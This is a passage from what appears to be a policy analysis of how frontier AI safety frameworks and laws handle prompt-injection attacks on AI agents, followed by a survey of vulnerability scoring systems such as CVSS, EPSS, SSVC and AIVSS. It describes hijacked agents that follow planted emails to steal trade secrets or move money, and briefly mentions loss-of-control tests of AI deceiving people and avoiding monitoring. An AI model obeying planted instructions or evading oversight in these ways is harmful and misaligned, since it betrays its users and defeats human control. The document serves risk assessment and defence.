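A model receives a High rating if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning it could be a material factor in the outcome. It receives a Critical rating if continued development alone could do so, or if the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. In either case, Meta may deploy the model only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The previous version had stricter wording, with "Stop" as the measure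 for Critical models and "Do not release" for High ones.

An attack on an agent could come close to one of Meta's cyber scenarios, in which an AI system makes it much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI to compromise an organisation with ordinary security and cause mass casualties or "significant financial loss". Meta's examples include the comprehensive theft of a company's critical intellectual property through a chain of techniques. A planted email that led a company's own agent to collect and send out its trade secrets would have much the same result. Meta gives no figure for significant financial loss, but the loss from the theft of one company's secrets would usually be far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

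However, the abilities that Meta associates with this scenario are those of a skilled attacker, such as running a whole intrusion without detection, writing malware that evades security software, and mapping complex networks. A hijacked office assistant might need none of them, because it already has access to the company's systems. Meta could therefore describe the harm correctly but miss this route to it by testing for the wrong abilities.

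Meta's first cyber test consists of simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and few defences. If a model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is moderate or lower. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back deployment until harder tests are complete. A model that is bad at hacking can pass this stage regardless of the permissions it will have in the finished product.

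Unlike Google, Meta addresses prompt injection directly. It commits to testing how susceptible its models are in common agentic uses and to protecting them with several layers of defence, including LlamaFirewall, which screens incoming text and checks the model's reasoning for signs of an attack. But Meta sets no maximum attack success rate, and its cyber risk ratings don't depend on the test results.

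Meta publishes such numbers elsewhere. Its illustrative standard for one biological weapons test is that at least 80% of the model's responses should be refusals or otherwise safe, or at least 40% when testers use typical attacks to get around the refusals. A similar limit for prompt injection would be easy to state but harder to choose, because CAISI's tests showed that a single success rate can combine trivial and serious outcomes. Meta has promised to publish results on resistance to attack in the preparedness reports that accompany its major releases, so readers could compare models even without a pass mark.

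Another weakness is that Meta mainly treats attackers as people who use the model. For products that keep the weights private, its example is an adversary with access to the model's API, but an indirect attacker doesn't need that access.

Meta gives more weight to tools than Google does. It rates a model together with the tools and scaffolding available in the planned deployment, so the same model can receive different ratings in different products. Meta may need a new preparedness report when tools or agent scaffolding materially increase capabilities in one of the framework's risk areas, but a system keeps its existing rating after smaller changes. Meta also promises to update a report when a major incident, a deployment that gives the model more "affordances" (opportunities to act), or another change in circumstances materially alters its risk assessment. Access to mailboxes could plausibly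 count as a new affordance, although Meta's example is a move from a closed product to an open release of the weights.

In Meta's table linking risk ratings to measures, security means protecting the weights from theft and tampering. Meta comes closest to addressing catastrophic agent compromise much later, in a list of emerging risks. There it warns that AI systems running power grids, water treatment plants or robots could cause harm "through exploitation via adversarial attack", though its sample scenario concerns people who deliberately use machines as weapons. Meta considers the science too immature to make this a formal category, so the warning does not currently affect its risk ratings.

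### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA

Developers' safety frameworks commonly emphasize capabilities and model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine had capability thresholds and eleven had measures to protect model weights.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and deploys it only if the rating is low or medium after safeguards. Its testers may connect the model to whatever tools bring out the capability they are measuring. They repeat the full assessment if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, though both of Microsoft's examples of such a change concern fine-tuning.

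Microsoft leaves risks that depend heavily on the use case to its broader governance programme, which covers products as well as models and includes most of its work on agents. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and expanded its testing and monitoring of agentic systems. These reviews could catch a dangerous combination of permissions that a capability test would miss. That makes the frontier framework's narrow scope less worrying, but customers still can't learn from the framework what result would lead Microsoft to withhold an agent.

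Amazon's framework has three thresholds, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon won't deploy a model that reaches one of them until it has added appropriate safeguards. The framework dates from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) at Amazon still used it to test the company's Nova 2.0 Lite model. It mentions prompt injection once, alongside jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training), as a way around the model's safeguards that input filters should block. Amazon's security measures protect the model's weights and safeguards, and it reassesses deployed models before major updates that could improve their underlying capabilities.

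xAI describes agent compromise more plainly than the other three. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, it says it continually tests and improves resistance to prompt injection attacks that "hijack and redirect Grok-powered applications toward nefarious purposes". Oddly, the sentence comes in a passage about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which leaves it unclear whether xAI has ordinary theft in mind.

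xAI may also re-evaluate a model if new uses or integrations into its systems materially increase risk. It may temporarily shut down a system if letting it run would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of harm. Both powers would suit an agent that attackers were exploiting, but "may" leaves the choice to xAI. Its security section deals with the theft of weights and the copying of models through their outputs, and also covers the confidentiality of users' content. That last commitment at least concerns the person whose data a hijacked agent could leak.

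NVIDIA's approach looks more promising for agents because, as METR notes, its risk categories depend on intended use and level of autonomy as well as capability. The same model could therefore move to a higher category when a company gives it more freedom to act. The practical effect was limited at first because NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, according to its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025).

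### SB 53 and the $1 billion bar

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model providing expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

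A compromised agent could meet this definition. If an attacker plants an instruction and leaves, nobody is supervising the agent when it moves money out of a company's accounts. The case is less clear if the attacker steers the agent step by step, because someone could argue that the attacker is providing human oversight. That reading would be strange, because an incident would count for less when a criminal was more closely involved. The wording about evading control also fits awkwardly, because a hijacked agent is outside its user's control but may not have tried to escape it.

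The amount of damage is a more practical obstacle. At a loss of $10,000 per victim, an attacker would have to compromise 100,000 agents to cause $1 billion in losses. That would be a very large attack, though far smaller than one that would reach the Preparedness Framework's threshold. One agent with access to a large payment system could also cause $1 billion in losses. The losses must also come from a single incident. A message that spread quickly through one widely used product might qualify, but separate thefts over several months probably would not.

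SB 53's definition of harm is broad enough to cover some attacks on agents, but its rule on thresholds is narrower. METR quotes the rule as requiring a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer could satisfy this rule without setting a threshold for an agent's permissions or its exposure to untrusted material. The law's provision on cybersecurity practices concerns unreleased model weights. Even so, a developer that foresaw a billion-dollar attack through its agents would have trouble arguing that the danger was outside the law's subject matter.

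### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale through the products and services built on the models, and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition includes no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

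Some of this fits agent compromise better than SB 53 does. A flaw that exposed the mail of millions of people could threaten fundamental rights even if nobody could put a price on the damage. Weaknesses shared by agents built on the same model could also meet the requirement about spreading at scale. The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is harder to meet, because attackers can hijack weak models too, sometimes more easily. The argument that hijacking is a systemic risk would be stronger if people gave an agent wide access because its model was so capable.

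The Code's main risk categories are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. xAI, which follows the Code here, says it may also identify other risks, and its analysis includes a model's affordances. A provider could assess hijacking as a way of causing one of the four harms, or as a separate risk that it identified itself.

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR reproduces, companies must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. They may also include a model's propensities, estimates of risk or "other suitable metrics". A company could therefore combine a capability level with the success rate of prompt injection or the value of what an agent can reach, but it could not base a tier on those measures alone.

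The Code's security provisions mainly protect the model against theft, unauthorised access and insiders, with particular attention to unreleased weights. Loosely speaking, an outsider who steers a customer's agent has gained unauthorised access to a model, but most of the listed protections would do little to stop such an attack.

Law and company policy resemble each other partly because lawmakers borrowed from the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, notes that legislation uses the companies' frameworks as a source and point of reference. The companies now revise their frameworks to comply with the resulting laws. If the early frameworks omitted a danger, the laws and the revised frameworks could easily omit it too.

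### How OpenAI applies the two texts

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly explains how the company meets both sets of requirements. OpenAI (2026) announced it on May 28 and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document sets a lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

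The lower bar doesn't come with more sensitive tests for attacks on agents. OpenAI sorts cyber risk into three tiers, and the upper two closely resemble the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework. An ordinary assistant with access to a company's bank account could therefore put more than $1 billion at risk while its model remained in the lowest tier.

A hijacked agent fits OpenAI's definition of loss of control more easily. The definition includes the inability to reliably direct a model, and a user whose agent is obeying a stranger can no longer direct it reliably. It also includes autonomous conduct that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it. But OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory, measure how well a model can work alone, deceive people and avoid monitoring. None measures how easily an outsider can redirect an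 agent.

OpenAI must reassess models subject to the EU's AI Act when their circumstances change. It will update a model's Model Report, the record of its risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. One example it gives is that "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". It must complete a systemic risk assessment before updating the report.

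This example doesn't require the model to have become more capable, so it suits agents better than the Preparedness Framework's clause on deployment changes. Suppose OpenAI gave dots the power to approve large company payments. The weights might stay the same, but OpenAI would have to reassess if the new power materially undermined its earlier conclusion that the systemic risk was acceptable. A customer connecting the model to its own payment system would not be an integration into OpenAI's systems, though the word "use" might cover it.

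The duty has limits, since a new integration that exposed customers to frequent small thefts might never affect the systemic risk assessment. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A large expansion of permissions could therefore pass the regular check without prompting an update. OpenAI would then have to notice the added risk another way, such as through its monitoring or an incident.

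A reassessment that found an unacceptable risk could have serious consequences, because OpenAI says it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. It doesn't say how quickly it would withdraw an integration already in use. Its incident plan has a procedure for determining severity, but the framework doesn't include the scale.

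The security section covers training data and customer data as well as model weights. OpenAI also runs its models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default, which could make it harder for a hijacked agent to send data out. However, OpenAI lists this measure under insider threats, and an agent that a customer has authorised to send email could still send data out that way.

### The frameworks compared

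Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, found that updated frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. In the table below, "agent attack surface" means exposure to outsiders. A "numerical severity measure" is a figure for how bad the harm would be, which excludes scores on capability tests. "Silent" means the framework does not address the point.

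| Framework | Trigger | Harm bar | Agent attack surface | Numerical severity measure | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Four capability or usage thresholds | Catastrophe, such as destabilised global systems | No hijacking category; sabotage threshold considers access | Silent on attacks against agents | Executives judge risks and benefits; firm delays only in two AI-research cases |
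| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High or Critical capability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No hijacking category; some deployment changes require review | Harm bar only | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise severe risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Risk tiers based on capability | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Silent on prompt injection; riskier integrations can require reassessment | Harm bar only | No deployment while remaining risk is unacceptable |
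| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical or Tracked Capability Level | "Severe" or "significant" harm | Silent on prompt injection; tests include tools | Silent | Governance body must accept remaining risk |
| Meta, version 2 | Substantial contribution to a threat scenario | Mass casualties, significant financial loss, or failure of key controls | Tests for prompt injection; no pass mark | Silent | Safeguards must reduce risk to moderate or lower |
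| Microsoft, February 2026 | High or critical capability rating | Threat to national security or large-scale public safety | Silent on prompt injection; leaves context-dependent risks to wider programme | Silent | Rating must fall to low or medium |
| Amazon, 2025 | Critical Capability Threshold | Severe public safety risk | Input filters should block prompt injection | Silent | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
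| xAI, June 2026 | Assessment of systemic risk | Serious harm to people, property or national security | Tests resistance to hijacking; riskier integrations may prompt review | Estimates severity but gives no scale in its risk analysis | Risk must be acceptable; may shut a system down |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Risk category | Extends beyond catastrophe to unlawful discrimination at scale | Category depends partly on use and autonomy | Risk categories | METR lists conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment |

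## Severity and likelihood scores in ordinary software security

Most of the frontier safety frameworks have no numerical scale for how much damage an attack on an agent would do, though ordinary software security has several. Researchers disclose far more flaws than any organisation can repair, so security teams use scores to decide what to fix first. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Other measures estimate how likely attackers are to use a flaw, or recommend an action without giving a number. AI developers could borrow any of them, but these measures were mostly designed for a single flaw in a particular piece of software, and the damage from a compromised agent depends heavily on what else the agent can reach.

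### How CVSS rates a flaw

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, maintains CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023. FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), defines eleven base metrics. Five describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and six describe the damage. An analyst picks a value for each metric from a short list, and these values, together called the vector, determine the score.

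FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Data Representations* gives the full vector for CVE-2023-22394, a flaw that let attackers disable devices running Junos OS, the operating system of Juniper Networks' routers and firewalls. A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw.

| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Values, most severe first | Junos flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network |
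| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must get past built-in defences | Low, High | Low |
| Attack requirements | Whether the attack works only in certain conditions, such as with exact timing | None, Present | None |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None, Passive, Active | None |
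| Vulnerable system: confidentiality, integrity, availability | Damage to the system that contains the flaw | High, Low, None for each | None, None, High |
| Subsequent system: confidentiality, integrity, availability | Damage to other systems | High, Low, None for each | None, None, Low |

The flaw scores 8.7, which is High. An attacker could use the network to stop the device from working, without an account or anyone else's help, but could not read or alter its data. A score of 0.0 means no severity, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and anything above that is Critical.

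The last two rows separate harm to the system that contains the flaw from harm to any other system, called a subsequent system. If a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker read files on the computer that hosts it, the host is a subsequent system. Analysts draw the boundary around software that works as a unit under one set of security rules, so a database that serves only a smart speaker counts as part of the speaker. The boundary is harder to draw for an agent, which may do most of its damage in mailboxes and bank accounts that belong to other systems.

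FIRST calls the base score a measure of severity, which here covers more than the harm a successful attack would do. Two flaws that cause identical damage can get different scores because one can be exploited over the internet and the other requires physical access to the machine. To judge the harm alone, a reader has to look at the six damage metrics in the vector.

### Adjusting the score to a deployment

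Software vendors usually publish only the base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case because the vendor doesn't know how each customer uses the product. Customers can then adjust it with two other groups of metrics.

The threat group has one metric, exploit maturity. The customer records whether attackers have targeted the flaw or have tools that make exploiting it easy, whether only public demonstration code exists, or whether no attacks, tools or demonstration code are known. A blank counts as the first and most severe option, so threat information can only lower the score. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, only 3 to 5% of flaws with CVE numbers have known exploits.

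The environmental group covers the customer's own defences and how much the affected system matters. FIRST's example of an unimportant system is a screen showing a cafeteria menu, since staff can tell people what is for lunch. In another example, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device scores 9.3, and putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7. With several further defences and no reported exploit, it falls to 2.0. Customers can also raise a score, for instance if their setup gives everyone administrator privileges that the product normally restricts.

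Capability thresholds mostly lack an adjustment for the deployment environment. A developer that connected a model to more sensitive accounts could in principle record the change in an environmental score, even though the model's abilities had not changed.

But FIRST excludes from CVSS several factors relevant to frontier frameworks, including the number of customers affected, financial losses and threats to life. A customer can record a danger to human safety as an environmental metric, but the same value covers everything from one major injury to many deaths. No CVSS score therefore corresponds to SB 53's thresholds for casualties and financial losses.

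CVSS also has supplemental metrics, which provide context without changing the score. One of them, value density, distinguishes an attack on a single email program from an attack on a central mail server. The metric would be useful for comparing an agent that can read one mailbox with an agent that can read a whole company's mail.

### Scoring a chain

CVSS rates flaws individually, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives guidance on scoring chains of flaws. An analyst can combine the least restrictive exploitability values and the most damaging impact values in the chain into one vector. FIRST says chaining is not a formal metric, and that the analyst should list the separate flaws and their scores alongside the combined result.

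In FIRST's example, flaw A lets an attacker with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. Flaw B lets a stranger run code on the computer over the network if a user does something minor, but it does little direct damage. An attacker can use B to get the access that A requires. The chain's vector therefore combines B's easy entry with A's serious damage.

Flaw A scores 8.5 by itself. FIRST doesn't give a score for the chain, but under the version 4.0 rules the chain scores 8.7. The increase is small, even though the chain lets anyone on the internet exploit a flaw that otherwise requires an account. The top of the scale is crowded, partly because about 15 million possible vectors share 101 scores.

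The guidance also says little about the steps in between. A chain of six flaws gets the same score as a chain of two if their combined values are the same. Under a literal reading, even a very difficult middle step can have no effect on the score, because the analyst takes the least restrictive value for each exploitability metric. The combined score can show how serious a chain's outcome is, but it is a poor guide to whether an attacker will reach it.

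An analyst also has to know that the chain exists. FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes that they are confident an attacker can achieve. If a web server reveals its administrator's password, the analyst counts the loss of the password but not control of the server, unless they know the attacker has somewhere to log in. This rule is a sensible guard against speculation, but it can leave the first flaw in a chain with a modest score. An agent's developer often won't know the whole chain either, because customers may connect the tools that complete it after release.

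### Estimating whether attackers will use a flaw

Exploit maturity gives only a rough idea of likelihood, whereas the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a probability. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, which estimated the chance that attackers would exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. The current version looks 30 days ahead and updates its estimates daily. Its machine-learning model uses information such as the flaw's age, the vendor, mentions online and any public exploit code (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025).

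GitHub (2024) gives the example of a flaw with an EPSS score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile. The score means the flaw has about a 91% chance of being exploited in the next 30 days. The percentile means that 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited, but it does not measure the chance of exploitation itself.

Security teams judge such forecasts partly by their efficiency and coverage. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines efficiency as the share of prioritised flaws that attackers actually exploit, and coverage as the share of exploited flaws that the team prioritised. A team that fixes everything has perfect coverage but wastes most of its effort. The developers of EPSS used data on 6.4 million exploit attempts to build version 3. Their paper, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), reports that this version improved on both measures compared with strategies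 based on CVSS.

Empirical Security, which trains the EPSS model, announced version 5 for June 15, 2026 in *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Version 5 scores all of the more than 318,000 published CVEs. It got 0.633 on a measure of ranking quality, up from 0.514 for version 4, where a random guess would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0. The company argues that choosing what to fix by severity is inefficient, because repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7.0 can mean repairing more than half of all published flaws. By comparison, Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reported evidence that attackers were exploiting around 12,000 flaws a month.

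EPSS doesn't account for the damage an attack would do or the defences of any particular organisation. It also scores only flaws with CVE numbers, so it may not cover an agent that a company has made dangerous by combining permissions badly.

A low EPSS score can also be misleading for rare but serious attacks. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen et al., 2026) compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers hit in 2015. Equipment in power substations gets very low EPSS scores because criminals have trouble making money from attacking it, so a low score is less reassuring when the attacker's goal is to cause a blackout.

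To make the scores easier to compare, Hellsten and colleagues converted the 30-day probability *p* into a yearly one with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30). A 1% chance over 30 days becomes about 11.5% over a year. The formula assumes that the probability stays constant all year, an assumption they call naive.

A simpler source of evidence is a list of flaws that attackers have already used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from CAISI, publishes one, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. In August 2023 it contained 984 flaws, about 0.5% of all CVEs. One entry is Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. According to the practitioner's guide *Worked Examples*, Log4Shell had the maximum CVSS 3.1 score of 10.0, and CISA gave federal agencies until December 24, 2021, to deal with it.

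A flaw's presence in the catalog is strong evidence that it is dangerous, but its absence is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Hellsten and colleagues note that dangerous flaws can be left out because the vendor has not acknowledged them or no patch exists. Some of these researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which has a competing score, but the limitation is real. A catalog of past attacks is also least useful for a new kind of product, because attackers have had little time to attack it.

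### From a score to an action

A security team with a CVSS score and an EPSS probability still has to decide what to do about a flaw. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in 2019, replaces the score with a decision tree. The team arrives at an action by answering a few questions about the flaw and the affected system. Software vendors, their customers and the organisations that coordinate disclosure have different trees because they make different decisions.

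CISA's version has four possible outcomes. "Track" means the organisation can fix the flaw on its normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same but with closer monitoring. "Attend" means it should fix the flaw sooner than usual and involve senior staff. "Act" means it should fix the flaw as soon as possible and involve its leadership.

Suppose a hospital finds Log4Shell on the server that holds its patient records. It starts the tree by rating exploitation as "active", because attackers are already using the flaw. Next, it determines that attackers can automate the attack across many targets, because Log4Shell lets someone without an account run code remotely. It rates the technical impact as "total", because the attacker can take control of the software. Finally, it rates the effect on its essential work and on people's well-being, which is high for patient records. These answers lead to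 the decision "Act".

If the same flaw is on a computer that runs the cafeteria menu and gives no access to anything important, only the last answer changes. The effect is now low, so the outcome is "Attend". The CVSS base score would be the same for both machines.

SSVC makes the reasons for a decision easy to see, so a team that disagrees with the outcome can point to the answer it disputes. But the decision tree's designers still had to judge which combinations of answers deserve urgent action. The outcomes also concern how fast to fix a flaw, not whether to release a product.

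### The probability of a whole chain

EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a particular flaw somewhere. The owner of a system may want to know how likely an attacker is to complete a whole chain of attack steps against it. Security researchers use probabilistic attack graphs to estimate this. Each point in the graph represents something the attacker has gained, such as an account or access to a server, and each arrow represents a step that could take the attacker further. Each step has a probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

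To get the probability of a complete path, the analyst multiplies these conditional probabilities:

P(path) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

In the earlier mailbox example, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the assistant reads the planted email. If it does, there is a 0.2 chance that it follows the instructions and collects confidential messages. If it collects them, there is a 0.1 chance that it manages to send them to the attacker. The probability of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

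Making an attack less likely to succeed does not reduce the damage when it does succeed. If the stolen messages would cost the company $50 million and the attack succeeds 1% of the time, the average loss is $500,000 per attempt, the same as for an attack with a 50% chance of causing $1 million in damage. A large company might treat the two attacks alike, but a small company should not if only the $50 million loss would put it out of business. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to catastrophes.

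A 1% chance can also become a high one if the attacker keeps trying. With 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent, because an attack that has failed once may keep failing for the same reason. When CAISI staff repeated their attacks, the success rate rose far less than it would have with independent attempts.

Dependence between steps can make a chain much more likely than it appears. Suppose a filter misses 10% of malicious emails, and a model tested without the filter follows the instructions in 10% of them. Together, the two defences fail on 1% of the emails if their failures are independent, but on 10% if the same emails cause both failures. In the second case, an analyst who tested each defence separately and multiplied the failure rates would underestimate the risk tenfold.

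*Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) combines the EPSS scores of many flaws to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them. It multiplies the probabilities that each flaw will not be exploited and subtracts the product from 1. For three flaws with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.64. This method is appropriate when an attacker needs only one of the flaws, but it would greatly overstate the likelihood of an attack chain that needs all three.

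EPSS scores are also poor substitutes for the probabilities in an attack graph. A flaw may score high because attackers often use it elsewhere, even though a firewall blocks it in this network. A flaw that few attackers use may score low and still work nearly every time for someone who already has a foothold. For agents, the conditional probabilities would have to come from tests of the particular system, and few of those tests follow an attack through every step.

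### Arithmetic with ratings

One of the main criticisms of CVSS concerns how it turns words into numbers. Ratings such as Low and High are ordinal, which means that they put things in order without specifying how far apart they are. Version 3.1 nevertheless assigned a number to each rating and combined the numbers in a formula, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* goes through step by step. For exploitability, the formula was:

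8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The ratings do not justify any particular set of numbers. Calling one loss of confidentiality High and another Low doesn't establish that the first is two or three times as bad. Different numbers would change the order of some flaws in the ranking, and nobody could tell from the ratings alone which order was right. CERT/CC, the Software Engineering Institute's centre for coordinating the disclosure of flaws, published criticisms of CVSS in 2018 and developed SSVC to try to improve on it.

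FIRST took a different approach in CVSS 4.0, sorting the 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups and asking experts to compare the groups' severity. It then turned their answers into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. Five of the CVSS working group's more than 30 members marked where they thought the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical should go, and FIRST averaged their choices.

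This answers much of the criticism, because the order of the groups now comes from expert judgement about whole combinations. The calculator still does some ordinal arithmetic. It places a vector within its group by counting the steps between it and the group's most severe vector, as if the steps were comparable in size. FIRST intends these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

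In the new method, a large gap in Elo points means that experts would usually agree on which group is worse. The gap doesn't measure the difference in harm, so a flaw with a score of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as one with a score of 4.

### Disagreement between scorers

Even a well-designed scale is of limited use if people apply it differently. Hellsten and colleagues describe a survey by Wunder and colleagues of 196 professional CVSS users, which found that ratings differed between users and that the same user's ratings changed over time. Wunder and colleagues attributed much of the inconsistency to ambiguous definitions, especially of Scope, a metric that recorded whether a flaw could affect resources outside the vulnerable component's authority.

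The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and another organisation disagreed, for example, about the attack complexity of CVE-2020-7880. The other organisation had rated it High, while NVD rated it Low because its analyst found no need for special timing, secret information or an intercepted connection. All the other ratings shown in NVD's comparison matched.

FIRST has tried to fix both problems in version 4.0, which replaces Scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and subsequent systems. It also moves timing and similar conditions from attack complexity into a new attack requirements metric. These changes should help, but the survey's findings about Scope can't show whether analysts agree more under the new definitions. Analysts now have to decide where one system ends and another begins, and they could disagree about that too.

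A security specialist quoted by Vijayan in *CVSS 4.0 Offers Significantly More Patching Context* warns against comparing scores across CVSS versions, because the criteria are different. A fixed limit such as "nothing above 7" could therefore become stricter or looser when FIRST updates CVSS, even if the products have not changed.

### Severity mistaken for risk

The most common complaint about CVSS is that many organisations rely on the base score alone to decide what to fix, although it contains no information about current attacks or the customer's defences. Christopher Turner, who works on NVD at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, called this practice "simply incorrect" in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*. SANS Internet Storm Center gives the example of a flaw scored 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks, which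 is less dangerous in practice than a flaw scored 6.5 that criminals use in ransomware chains.

Tan and colleagues, whose work Hellsten and colleagues summarise, looked at roughly 132,000 flaws with CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records and found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. Over 360 days, EPSS scores changed for an average of 677 flaws a day. Medium-severity flaws had the highest proportion of increases, so a team that dismissed them and never rechecked them could miss a growing danger.

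FIRST agrees that the base score should not be used alone to assess risk. It says customers should also fill in the threat and environmental metrics, which bring the result "much closer" to risk. This is a fair reply to people who blame CVSS for a use its maintainers warn against. But FIRST acknowledges that the environmental data takes customers considerable effort to collect and that there are few outside sources for it.

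Adding a second scoring system does not settle which flaws to fix first, because the systems often disagree. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft patched between April and July 2024. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. CVSS, SSVC and the Microsoft index put too many flaws in their high-priority categories, while EPSS flagged very few. Of the flaws that attackers later exploited, only 19.9% ever had an EPSS score above 0.5, and more than 22% had no EPSS score before the exploitation.

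The EPSS result is less serious than it looks, because about one in ten flaws scored at 10% will be exploited if the scores are accurate, and a team can act on scores below 50%. The missing scores are a bigger problem, since no cut-off would have flagged those flaws in time.

Koscinski and colleagues concluded that the scoring systems measure different things and that security teams should combine several signals. Hellsten and colleagues also found strong disagreement between scores in their power grid network and suggested hybrid scores. A hybrid could help a team with thousands of flaws to repair and limited time. It is less suitable for judging catastrophic risk, because combining likelihood and severity in one number can give a frequent nuisance the same score as a rare disaster.

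## Severity scores written for AI agents

CVSS rates a flaw in software, but the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that has a long memory, wide permissions and nobody checking what it does. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to include these features in the score. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (November 2025) described it as a draft, with version 1.0 expected in 2026. OWASP published version 0.8 in March 2026, and version 1.0 does not seem to be out yet.

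Employees of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA are among the project's founding members, but none of the frontier safety frameworks compared earlier uses AIVSS scores. Some AI developers are also working on severity ratings for jailbreaks, but these measure something different from AIVSS scores.

### From a CVSS score to an AIVSS score

OWASP starts from the idea that an agent's abilities multiply the damage a flaw can do. Its example is SQL injection, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but worse in an agent that can read the database, work out what the results mean and email them to a competitor.

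The scorer begins with a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP doesn't allow version 3.1 scores, mainly because version 4.0 rates damage to other systems separately. The scorer should count every system an attacker could reach through the agent's tools, the other agents it communicates with, and the permissions it passes on.

Next, the scorer rates the agent on ten amplification factors, giving each one 0, 0.5 or 1.

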